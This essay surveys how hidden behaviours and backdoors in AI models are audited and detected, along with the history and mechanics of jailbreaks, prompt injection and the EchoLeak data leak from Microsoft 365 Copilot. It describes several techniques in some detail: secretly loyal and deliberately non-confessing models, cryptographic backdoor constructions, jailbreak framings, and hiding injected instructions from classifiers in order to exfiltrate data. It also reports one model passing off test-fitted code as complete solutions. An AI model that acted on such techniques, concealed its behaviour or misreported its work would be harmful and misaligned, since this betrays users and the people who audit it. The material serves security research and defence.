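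Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a behaviour broader than a response to a fixed trigger but narrower than a general bias. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. In the main models, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition and in 2.5% or fewer of similar ones that didn't.

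Lamerton and Roger then looked for it with five kinds of query-based test, which included asking the model directly, writing the opening of its reply and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. They varied how much the auditor knew beforehand.

| What the auditor knew | Share of replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
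| The above, and the condition that brings the loyalty out | 0% |
| That loyalty is possible and whom it favours, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and the model |

Each method produced only 30 replies per model at each level of knowledge, so a method with no successes could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%. But in the top three rows, all five methods scored zero on all seven trained models, across a total of 3,150 replies. Automated audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI system holds long test conversations with another, also failed to distinguish the trained models from untrained ones at these levels.

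Knowing the condition didn't help because the auditor still had to guess the politician. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying every combination of condition and person, but admit that this soon becomes impractical. Running 20 conversations for each pairing of 100 conditions and 200 people would take 400,000 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger's study supports only half of the argument, because they didn't test any white-box methods. They think such methods might do better, and cite earlier work in which simple classifiers detected planted backdoors from a model's activations. Reading the training data did work. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how worrying they looked. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the top rating were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, one of the top three was.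 These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a better attacker could write data that looks harmless. An auditor would need the developer's training data to use this method, but hardly any knowledge of how the model computes.

### AuditBench

The best evidence against the argument comes from the AuditBench study itself. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or leaning towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version and made ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

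The agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. By default, the agent could only chat with the model and change the model's system prompt. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access required | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many texts | Queries | 58.0% |
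| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | Queries | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening words of the reply, with the same help | Queries | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | Queries | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's test conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools did better than the last row but never matched the best query-based ones. Some models had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Among these, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.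 In the hardest group of models, no tool, white-box or query-based, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

In one behaviour that resembled a backdoor more than most, the model gave purely positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. Another tool made the model write the user's messages. Because the model had learned what its users were supposed to be like, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

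This tool doesn't need access to the model's weights, but its designers had to know enough about training to expect a model to reproduce the kinds of conversation it had learned from. Using the tool also requires more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives.

Reading the internals did help the agent find a behaviour that showed up as scepticism about particular AI laws. On one version of the model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can interpret. Some of those features concerned government and regulation. But two of the query-based tools each helped the agent succeed in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

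AuditBench tests an AI agent rather than a human expert, and the agent often used its tools poorly. It never tried the plain version of raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. One model passed off answers written to fit the tests as complete solutions to programming problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming in that model, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles. An experienced researcher might have drawn the right conclusion. The low white-box scores may therefore partly reflect the agent's inability to interpret the results, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

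The choice of behaviours also favours testing from outside. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond show up in ordinary conversation, and the default agent recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. Some of the 14 behaviours depend on a topic or on who the user is, but none depends on a rare string. The 58.0% is therefore weak evidence of how an auditor would do against a three-token trigger. The white-box tools might not do much better, because several read activations from 50 general prompts, which probably wouldn't include a rare trigger.

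### How rare the condition is

Queries can work well when a flaw affects many inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, such as underestimating the risk for one group of patients or reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program written for the task by people who knew what kinds of flaw to expect found all 24.

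These models take 25 inputs, and the groups with underestimated risk contained between 6% and 13% of patients. A tester who picks 100 patients at random has about a 0.2% chance (0.94¹⁰⁰) of missing a group that contains 6% of patients. The chance that 100 random queries would hit the three-token trigger is less than one in a trillion. Liu and Yang's auditor also reported many problems that weren't there or were very small. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check the researchers set in advance, though most of those were real but small steps in the model's predictions.

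For flaws like these, the auditor's access may matter less than how much computation it can run. On two networks without planted flaws, the auditor described the model about as well with queries alone as with the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that the replies show how the system would behave in practice. The same test also works on any kind of model, and it is less risky for the developer than handing over the weights. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since query access can be necessary without being sufficient. The disagreement is over how often an auditor needs more, which depends largely on how rare the feared behaviour is.

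### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

There is a proven limit to what even full access to a model can reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The question is whether the bank could ever tell this classifier from one trained honestly.

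Goldwasser and colleagues show that a company can plant such a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only query it. They use digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier contains a checker that reads part of each input as a signature and, if the signature is valid, decides the output. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so queries don't reveal the backdoor. The method assumes only that there are one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on this assumption.

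An auditor with the weights might notice the checker, since this construction doesn't disguise it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. Even with full access, an auditor who knows that a backdoor exists can't always show what it does.

The result about weights concerns a narrower family of models. A random-feature classifier computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret key k every product gᵢ·k is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore of the answer. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81, and if the key adds 1.5, the cosine becomes −0.81.

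The auditor can read all the numbers and the training data and can even repeat the training of the wᵢ. Only the source of the random numbers is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling dishonestly chosen numbers from honestly chosen ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems have no efficient solution and base new encryption systems on that belief, but nobody has proved it. A similar construction, for networks with one hidden layer of another common type, relies on the assumed difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

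The theorem does not cover a typical language model. Developers usually train all the layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting numbers would survive that training. Their backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use it on any input.

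Where the theorem does apply, a specialist with the weights can't detect a backdoor any better than a customer who trusts the supplier, unless the specialist can solve the lattice problem. The remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss therefore don't depend on detection. A customer could supply the random numbers, or require proof that the supplier drew them fairly. The customer could also add noise to each input and average the answers, but this works only if the noise is larger than the change the key makes.

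### A working version

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the random-feature construction using two standard Python libraries. On a small classification task, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time and a model without the backdoor 68.4%. Adding the secret key changed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, while a random false key changed 48.9%. After they corrected how the program chose one of its settings, the real key changed 99.8%. Six statistical comparisons of the two models' weights and behaviour found no significant difference.

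The team concludes that anyone competent in scientific computing could build this backdoor. That seems to understate the skill required a little. Even with the 2022 paper to follow, the team had to work out part of the procedure that the paper does not explain in detail, which took a working knowledge of the mathematics. But it did not need special cryptographic software.

The experiment gives much weaker support to the claim that nobody can detect the backdoor. It used six standard comparisons, and no tester adapted them to the results. The comparisons also found no difference between two honest models, which shows that they don't raise false alarms but not that they would detect a real difference. The lattice argument applies as the numbers grow large, and Collins and colleagues say they chose sizes that were convenient to compute, with no evidence that the problem is hard at those sizes.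 They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives further training.

### Backdoors planted through data

A trainer who controls the random numbers or writes the weights directly has more power than someone who slips examples into a training set. Kaneko, at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, asked whether the weaker attacker could also plant a backdoor that a defender could not reconstruct. In Kaneko's model, the secret rule reaches the network only through labels that mark the training inputs on which it should misbehave.

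If an attacker can plant a rule in a network with poisoned labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it. Training that teaches the network the rule from m labelled examples is itself a method of learning the rule, so the defender can run the same training and get a model that follows the rule about as well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

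Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret. The first rule was easy to learn, and the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. The second was a version of a problem that cryptographers think is hard, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

In the proof, the defender has the weights, but the central step hardly uses them because the defender repeats the training instead of examining the backdoored model. The defender needs a set of inputs already sorted into those that set off the backdoor and those that don't, and an auditor facing a three-token trigger starts with none that set it off. Kaneko says that in practice such examples come from adversarial testing or incident investigations. By then the attacker may have used the backdoor.

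A company could collect examples sooner by screening inputs as they arrive, which doesn't require the weights. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that sort texts into categories and give a short reason for each decision. When a hidden trigger decides the category, the reason tends to have less to do with the text. Their method measures how much of the reason's wording comes from the text, and flags a decision if the overlap is unusually low compared with 256 clean examples. With the false alarm rate set at about 5%, it missed fewer attacks than every other detector they compared, across two models, five datasets and four kinds of attack.

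Those attackers had not prepared for this defence. Liu and Zou also tried attackers who trained the model to give convincing reasons for the wrong category. A slower method asks the model to quote its evidence, then checks whether the quotations alone lead to the same category. It caught some of these cases but did not restore the earlier level of protection.

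## Jailbreaks and prompt injections written by hand

Many people have found attacks by hand, for two reasons. One is that someone trying to talk a chatbot out of a refusal gets a readable reply after every attempt and can judge it without tools, whereas a tester looking for a three-token trigger can type for years without seeing anything unusual. The other is the way language models process instructions and learn to refuse.

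### Instructions and data in one text

When Willison wrote about Goodside's demonstration in September 2022, GPT-3's paying customers were building products by joining strings of text. A translation service, for example, sent the model a fixed instruction followed by the user's text, and nothing reliably marked that text as something to translate rather than obey.

Web developers had already solved this problem for databases. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Willison hoped language models could similarly have one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had two slots, and that text in the data slot could still take over. Goodside proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook got around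 this. Others suggested asking a second model to look for attacks, but Marco Buono showed the malicious text could include instructions for the second model too. By April 2023 Willison thought cleanly separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models.

Refusal is unreliable for a different reason. Whether a model refuses depends on its training examples, which can't cover everything a user might type. The model contains no list of forbidden subjects that a programmer could check.

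### A jailbreak and a prompt injection

Suppose a travel company has a chatbot that reads hotel listings and recommends a hotel. A customer who missed a flight asks it for a fake doctor's note to support an insurance claim, and it refuses. The customer then asks for a scene from a play in which a character reads such a note aloud, and the chatbot writes it. This is a jailbreak, because the user got something that the developer had trained the model to refuse.

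A hotel owner has added a sentence to the hotel's listing, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads the page to put this hotel first. Another customer asks an AI system for somewhere quiet near the station, and it recommends the owner's hotel. This is a prompt injection, and it harms a customer who typed nothing unusual.

Refusal training doesn't protect the second customer, because recommending hotels is what the chatbot is for and its reply contains nothing offensive. In a conversation with the analyst firm RedMonk, Willison said people often confuse moderation with security. Moderation stops a model from saying bad things, while security stops an attacker from using the model to leak private data or set off unwanted actions.

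### Who found prompt injection

Preamble, a Pittsburgh start-up, was testing GPT-3 in early May 2022. In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), chief executive Jeremy McHugh recalls that a line of ordinary English could cancel the instructions the team had given the model. In one test, the team asked GPT-3 to mark a list of sentences true or false, then added a line telling it which answer to give for one of them. Preamble says it reported the problem to OpenAI, which confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and that it sent OpenAI more examples the next day.

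McHugh credits his team with the discovery. Jon Cefalu, a researcher at the company, said he was the discoverer in a comment on *prompt injection extraction attacks against ai systems* (2022), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), an article for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi also credits Cefalu with the first report to OpenAI.

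McHugh had some background in both fields. In 2020 he was working on a doctorate about controlling text generators to keep them from writing phishing emails, and he says the company had a broad knowledge of secure coding. In a patent application he called the flaw "command injection", the name of an older attack in which a program passes a user's text to the operating system as a command.

Goodside's background was in data science. TWIML AI's *Riley Goodside* lists earlier jobs at the dating services OkCupid and Grindr and at the start-up CopyAI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, he spent most of 2022 posting his experiments with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 and apparently the model Preamble had tested.

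Goodside's discovery may not have been entirely independent. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Preamble published an academic paper on the flaw days before Twitter users hijacked the remote-work bot on 15 September. The paper could have been public when he posted on 11 or 12 September.

Willison named the flaw the day after Goodside's first posts, by analogy with SQL injection. He is a web developer who co-created Django, a popular framework for building websites. He and McHugh both named the flaw after software attacks they already knew. Willison's experience let him see at once why the trick mattered. But four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, he called himself a "security-minded engineer" who knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but not this one.

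McHugh argues that developers created the flaw by training models to follow instructions, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT in January 2022. Before that, he writes, a model continued any text it received, so there was nothing to hack. OpenAI warned at the time that this training might make models easier to misuse. McHugh's argument is convincing for jailbreaks, because a model that only continues text has no rules to break. It seems weaker for prompt injection. A translation service built on an older model would also have combined its instruction with a stranger's text, and the right text could presumably have diverted the model from translating, though less reliably.

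Kai Greshake found the indirect form of prompt injection in February 2023, the same month Liu got Bing Chat to print its rules. Greshake is a former penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems, according to NVIDIA's *Kai Greshake*. His colleague Christoph Endres calls him a gifted hacker in *How the Startup Sequire Technology Is Shaping Security Standards for Language Models*, an interview published by CISPA, a German information security research centre. Endres says Greshake first drew worldwide attention as a teenager, with a 2015 hack involving the database MongoDB. He also says Greshake rang him one evening to say he had found something too big for his blog. They took the idea to experts at CISPA and published a paper a week later.

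The team had experience in both AI and security. Endres began as an AI researcher and wrote his doctorate on driver assistance systems before moving to security, according to CERTAIN's *Talk with Dr. Christoph Endres*. Sahar Abdelnabi, who was joint lead author with Greshake, earned her doctorate at CISPA, according to her website.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or document and wait for someone else's assistant to retrieve them. Microsoft's Edge browser had a Bing Chat sidebar that could read the page a user was looking at. The researchers found that instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them.

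They wrote that an attacker could also send the instructions by email, put them in code that a programming assistant would read, or get a user to copy and paste them. A short instruction could tell the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else. These attacks could steal the user's data or make an email assistant pass messages on to other people's assistants.

Greshake and colleagues compared retrieving untrusted text with running a stranger's program, and adapted their list of threats from existing lists in computer security. They thought the attack needed less technical skill and less knowledge of machine learning than backdoors or other established attacks on models, and that researchers might have neglected it for that reason. It did require knowing how the software around the model puts together an assistant's prompt, but it didn't use Bing Chat's scores or gradients.

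### Twenty-eight people who attacked chatbots

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people doing this work in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was new. They started with people who were prominent in online discussions of the subject and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees' jobs included penetration testing, machine learning engineering, game design, art and doing inventory at a cannabis farm.

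Half of the 28 had postgraduate degrees, including eight with doctorates, and several worked at companies such as Microsoft and Google, so the group was not a cross-section of the public. But two had finished their formal education at high school, one had dropped out of community college, and one was self-taught. The researchers published jobs and education separately to protect people's identities, so readers cannot check whether the machine learning engineers used different techniques from the artist.

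Some of the people interviewed also appear in the earlier history. Inie and colleagues thank Willison, Greshake and Goodside among their participants, along with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who co-wrote the 2017 study of backdoored street-sign classifiers. One participant estimated that perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were active at the time. The interviews cover a small community whose members copied from each other, so participants who mentioned the same technique hadn't necessarily discovered it separately.

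Most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They relied on trial and error and on snap judgements about what would work, and several compared the activity to magic or alchemy. The researchers sorted what they heard into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in five families. They didn't test what each technique required, so the last column of the table is an estimate.

| Family | What the attacker does | What it helps to know |
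|---|---|---|
| Language | Changes the form of the request, for example by encoding it, writing it as program code or making it look like the developer's instructions | That models learn codes and programming languages from their training text |
| Rhetoric | Persuades the model as one might persuade a person, through distraction, small steps or an appeal to good motives | How people persuade each other |
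| Possible worlds | Describes a setting where the usual rules don't apply, such as an imaginary computer | A little about games, fiction or computing |
| Fictionalising | Asks for a poem, a game or a forum post, or gives the model a role to play | What different kinds of writing look like |
| Stratagems | Asks for another reply, starts a new conversation, raises the temperature or gets the model to suggest attacks | That a chatbot samples its replies and is influenced by the conversation so far |

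A participant said that one professional team began with an algorithmic method from the research literature, then went "back to square one" on the next systems and copied what Twitter users were doing. This is only one team's account, but the team had a technical method available and gave it up.

The interviews cover only early chatbots. By the time of publication, developers had blocked many of the techniques, partly because the participants shared them openly. One participant expected attacks that simply tell a model to drop its instructions to fade, and attacks that rely on real ambiguity about what is appropriate to last longer.

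### Beginners and contestants

Inie and colleagues interviewed people already known for breaking chatbots. For *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead used social media and word of mouth to recruit 92 people who had used ChatGPT. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who gave themselves 5 or less were the novices, and the other 46 were the experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to help write a believable fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

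Of the 46 novices, 39 started by simply typing the request, which failed every time. Then 21 made small changes, such as asking the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. But many novices later invented their own disguises, which were more varied than those of the experts, who tended to reuse well-known personas and excuses. One new approach was to say that the story would protect somebody. Every participant who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

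The experts still did better. They were more likely to get detailed answers and to succeed in several ways, while some novices failed completely. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference. Although Yu and colleagues conclude that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs", participants rated only their knowledge of jailbreaking, which someone can pick up from a forum without learning how a model works. The study therefore shows that familiarity with jailbreaking helped, but provides little evidence about whether knowledge of models did.

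Persistence may also explain part of the gap. The researchers scored each participant by their best reply and by the sum of all their scores, neither of which can fall with more attempts. If the experts made more attempts, they would have scored higher even with no more skill. About 90% of participants were 35 or under, and few rated themselves 8 or higher. A single task on one 2023 model also doesn't show how beginners would do against a newer system or a more dangerous request.

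The researchers then automated part of the work by having a language model repeatedly rewrite each of 766 failed attempts from the experiment while another model scored the replies. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the attempts succeeded. The program's rewriting rules came from what the researchers had learned about successful jailbreaks, so a user of such a tool would need even less skill than the novices had.

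Contests attract many more attackers, but they also influence which attacks people write. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Schulhoff and colleagues described in 2023, players almost always had to make a model print a fixed phrase. The ten levels varied the input filters, the surrounding instructions and the target text. Inie and colleagues wonder whether this goal changed people's strategies. It probably did, since a player who needs an exact phrase has little use for a long, sympathetic conversation. Contests have since become a way to test defences, and Nasr and colleagues ran one to compare human attackers with automated methods.

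### Why the attacks work

The people who wrote these attacks didn't need to know why they worked. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, machine learning researchers at Berkeley, proposed an explanation in *Jailbroken* (2023), which identified two ways safety training fails.

One weakness that jailbreaks exploit is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that sets the first two goals against the third. For example, the attacker can ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase that seems harmless. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow such a phrase in its training text, so the model tends to go on and answer the harmful request.

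The probability of an answer that starts this way is roughly

P(answer) = P(agreeing opening) × P(answer | agreeing opening)

Suppose a model opens its reply agreeably 2% of the time and, when it does, goes on to answer 90% of the time. It then does both 1.8% of the time. If an instruction about style raises the chance of an agreeable opening to 70%, the chance of both rises to 63%, with the 90% unchanged. These figures are invented, but the attack that Zou and colleagues computed with gradients a little later also raised the chance of an agreeable opening.

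The second failure is mismatched generalisation. A model learns many skills from its original training text, and safety training covers only some of them. For example, large models had learned Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow a request in Base64, but their safety training had probably included few or no examples of refusing one. Requests for unusual output formats exploit the same gap.

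Wei and colleagues checked the explanation by changing one part of an attack at a time. When they replaced the cheerful opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack included rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and when they reversed those rules, the attack failed on every request. These tests are better evidence than the attacks' success alone because they show which part mattered. Yu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a jailbreak that worked on many requests. Removing the statements about never refusing or the description of an evil persona cut its success rate by almost half, but renaming the characters made little difference.

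Wei and colleagues, who had only chat access to the models, then used the two ideas to design new attacks. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 requests taken from the companies' own safety tests, and on 317 more that they didn't look at until they had finished collecting data. The new attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies, and did better than existing jailbreaks. The researchers counted any reply that addressed the request as a success, whether or not it was accurate or useful.

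Wei and colleagues argue that making models bigger won't solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train models to do, and a more capable model may have more skills that safety training has missed. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter can't recognise a harmful request written in a code that the model can read but the filter can't.

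The explanation is still influential but isn't settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for many failures are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time. Both failures are described broadly enough to fit almost any jailbreak after it succeeds, so experiments that predict which attack will fail are more informative than lists of attacks that worked.

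In 2024, Anthropic researchers used a similar understanding of models to develop many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker fills a long prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, and newer models could read far more text at once. Someone who knew both facts had reason to expect that enough examples would outweigh the model's training to refuse.

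Some of these tricks came before the theory. Inie and colleagues' participants were already using Base64, role-play and worked examples in the winter of 2022–23, months before *Jailbroken* appeared. One said that adding a few examples fixed most failures to get the desired output. The participant who mentioned Base64 had a doctorate, though, so that example doesn't show that a layperson would have thought of it. The researchers' main contributions were to explain why such different tricks worked and to show how to produce more of them deliberately.

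### Whether intuition counts as knowledge of internals

Many people who wrote attacks by hand could predict a chatbot's behaviour well. One of Inie and colleagues' participants said that much of the skill lay in snap judgements about which techniques would work. In TWIML AI's *Mental Models for Advanced ChatGPT Prompting with Riley Goodside* (2023), Goodside discussed the ideas behind his prompting, including how a model generates one token at a time and how training on human preferences changes its replies. That is at least general knowledge of how models work, and it might seem odd to say that someone who can predict a system so well knows nothing about its internals.

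A person can learn to predict a model's behaviour by watching it. Inie and colleagues collected the metaphors that participants used for a model, which included a fortress, a vehicle, a cake with morality baked into it and a deity to invoke. These metaphors can't all be accurate, but people who used very different ones got models to misbehave. Practice probably helped them more than their theories did. Someone who has never heard of activations or gradients can learn that a chatbot is less likely to refuse a request that sounds urgent.

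Some techniques depended on a correct general picture of how models work. Someone who knows that a model samples its words has more reason to ask for the same reply again. Attacks that use rare tokens or end-of-text markers require knowing that a tokenizer exists. But nobody in these examples needed weights or mathematics, and formal education was a poor guide to who had this general knowledge. One participant who had left formal education after high school explained how models process end markers and predicted that attackers would give up English for inputs designed around the way models read text.

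## Flaws in the software around the model

The damage from an instruction hidden in a hotel listing is limited by what the assistant reading it can do. A chatbot that only recommends hotels may recommend the wrong one, while an assistant that can open an office worker's mailbox may leak its contents. Ordinary software sets these limits by controlling what the model can open, which addresses it can contact and how its reply appears on the screen.

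### Trust boundaries and confused deputies

A trust boundary is a place in a system where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a part with more power. Security engineers look for these boundaries because a program should check whatever crosses them. A mail server is on a trust boundary because anyone can send a message in but only employees can read the mailbox. When an assistant summarises the mailbox, its input text can contain both a stranger's message and the employee's private files.

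A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to write there, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

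Hardy thought the code that wrote the output was correct, but it became dangerous when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. The compiler was acting for both the company and the customer, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer without a token for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler.

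An AI assistant with access to mail or code is in the compiler's position. It acts with the employee's permissions and reads text from people who don't have them. The compiler received the file name as a separate item, but a model receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as one text. Capabilities could limit the damage if the software outside the model enforced them. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends them for AI agents. For example, an agent asked to summarise one message could have permission to read only that message, but then it couldn't look up the project the message mentions.

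### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks a question, its software searches the employee's mail, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can get text into the model's input by emailing an employee. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that a single email could make Copilot send an organisation's private data to an outsider. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, so Aim Labs called it a zero-click flaw.

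Microsoft's public description is very short. According to the copy of the record in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the vulnerability was an "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Most of the detail comes from the finders' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The attack had to get through five stages and exploited different kinds of weakness.

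| What had to happen | What stood in the way | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's search picks out the attacker's email when the employee asks about something else | Nothing, since outside mail and internal files went into the same input | Design of the assistant |
| The email gets past a filter that looks for injected instructions | A trained classifier | Limits of a learned filter |
| The model follows the email and selects sensitive information | The model's own judgement | Model behaviour |
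| The reply contains a link to an outside address, with the information inside the address | A program that removes such links | Ordinary web weakness, because the program missed one way of writing a link |
| The employee's browser contacts that address by itself | A rule that pictures may load only from approved sites | Ordinary web weakness, because a Microsoft Teams service on an approved site would fetch outside addresses on request |

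The finders got past the classifier by wording the email as though it were addressed to the human recipient, without mentioning an AI system. This required understanding what such a filter learns to recognise, but not access to the filter. In the last stage, they had the model include the link as an image in its reply, because browsers load images automatically. The Teams service was itself a confused deputy, because the browser trusted it and it made the request on the attacker's behalf.

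The finders came closest to the model's internals when they worked on the search. They assumed that the search, like many others, picked passages whose embeddings were close to the question's. Ravia's team reasoned that random spelling changes might move a passage's embedding a long way while leaving it readable to a language model. When they tested this on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. Two short phrases on unrelated subjects were more similar than that. In theory, an attacker could spread the embeddings of altered copies widely enough that one would be close to almost any question.

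The researchers had a working knowledge of embeddings and a hypothesis about them, but they couldn't use the hypothesis against Copilot because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. Instead, they wrote a long email that touched on many everyday office subjects, and Copilot's search picked it up for a range of questions. The attack succeeded with this simpler idea, which someone with only a general understanding of embeddings could have had.

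Ravia had led research in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, and his biography lists both traditional vulnerability research and AI research in the life sciences. That combination probably helped, but most of the work he describes is web security, such as checking the approved sites one by one for a service that would pass on a request. The leak was also simple to prove without a statistical argument, because a request containing the secret would arrive at the tester's own server.

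Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's rating includes a minor effect on data integrity and a "changed scope", which means that a flaw in one component affects resources controlled by another. Without those two factors the standard formula gives 7.5, which is probably how the database reached its rating. If so, the two disagreed partly over whether the flaw crossed a trust boundary.

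Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, reports that Copilot now removes embedded pictures and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It adds that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

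These changes block the routes by which data can leave, but the model is as easy to mislead as before. Reddy and Gujral also suggest putting labels around outside text and telling the model not to obey any instructions between the labels. That may help, but it resembles Goodside's quotation marks, which someone got around. They also propose tracking where each passage came from and limiting access accordingly, which is closer to Hardy's remedy.

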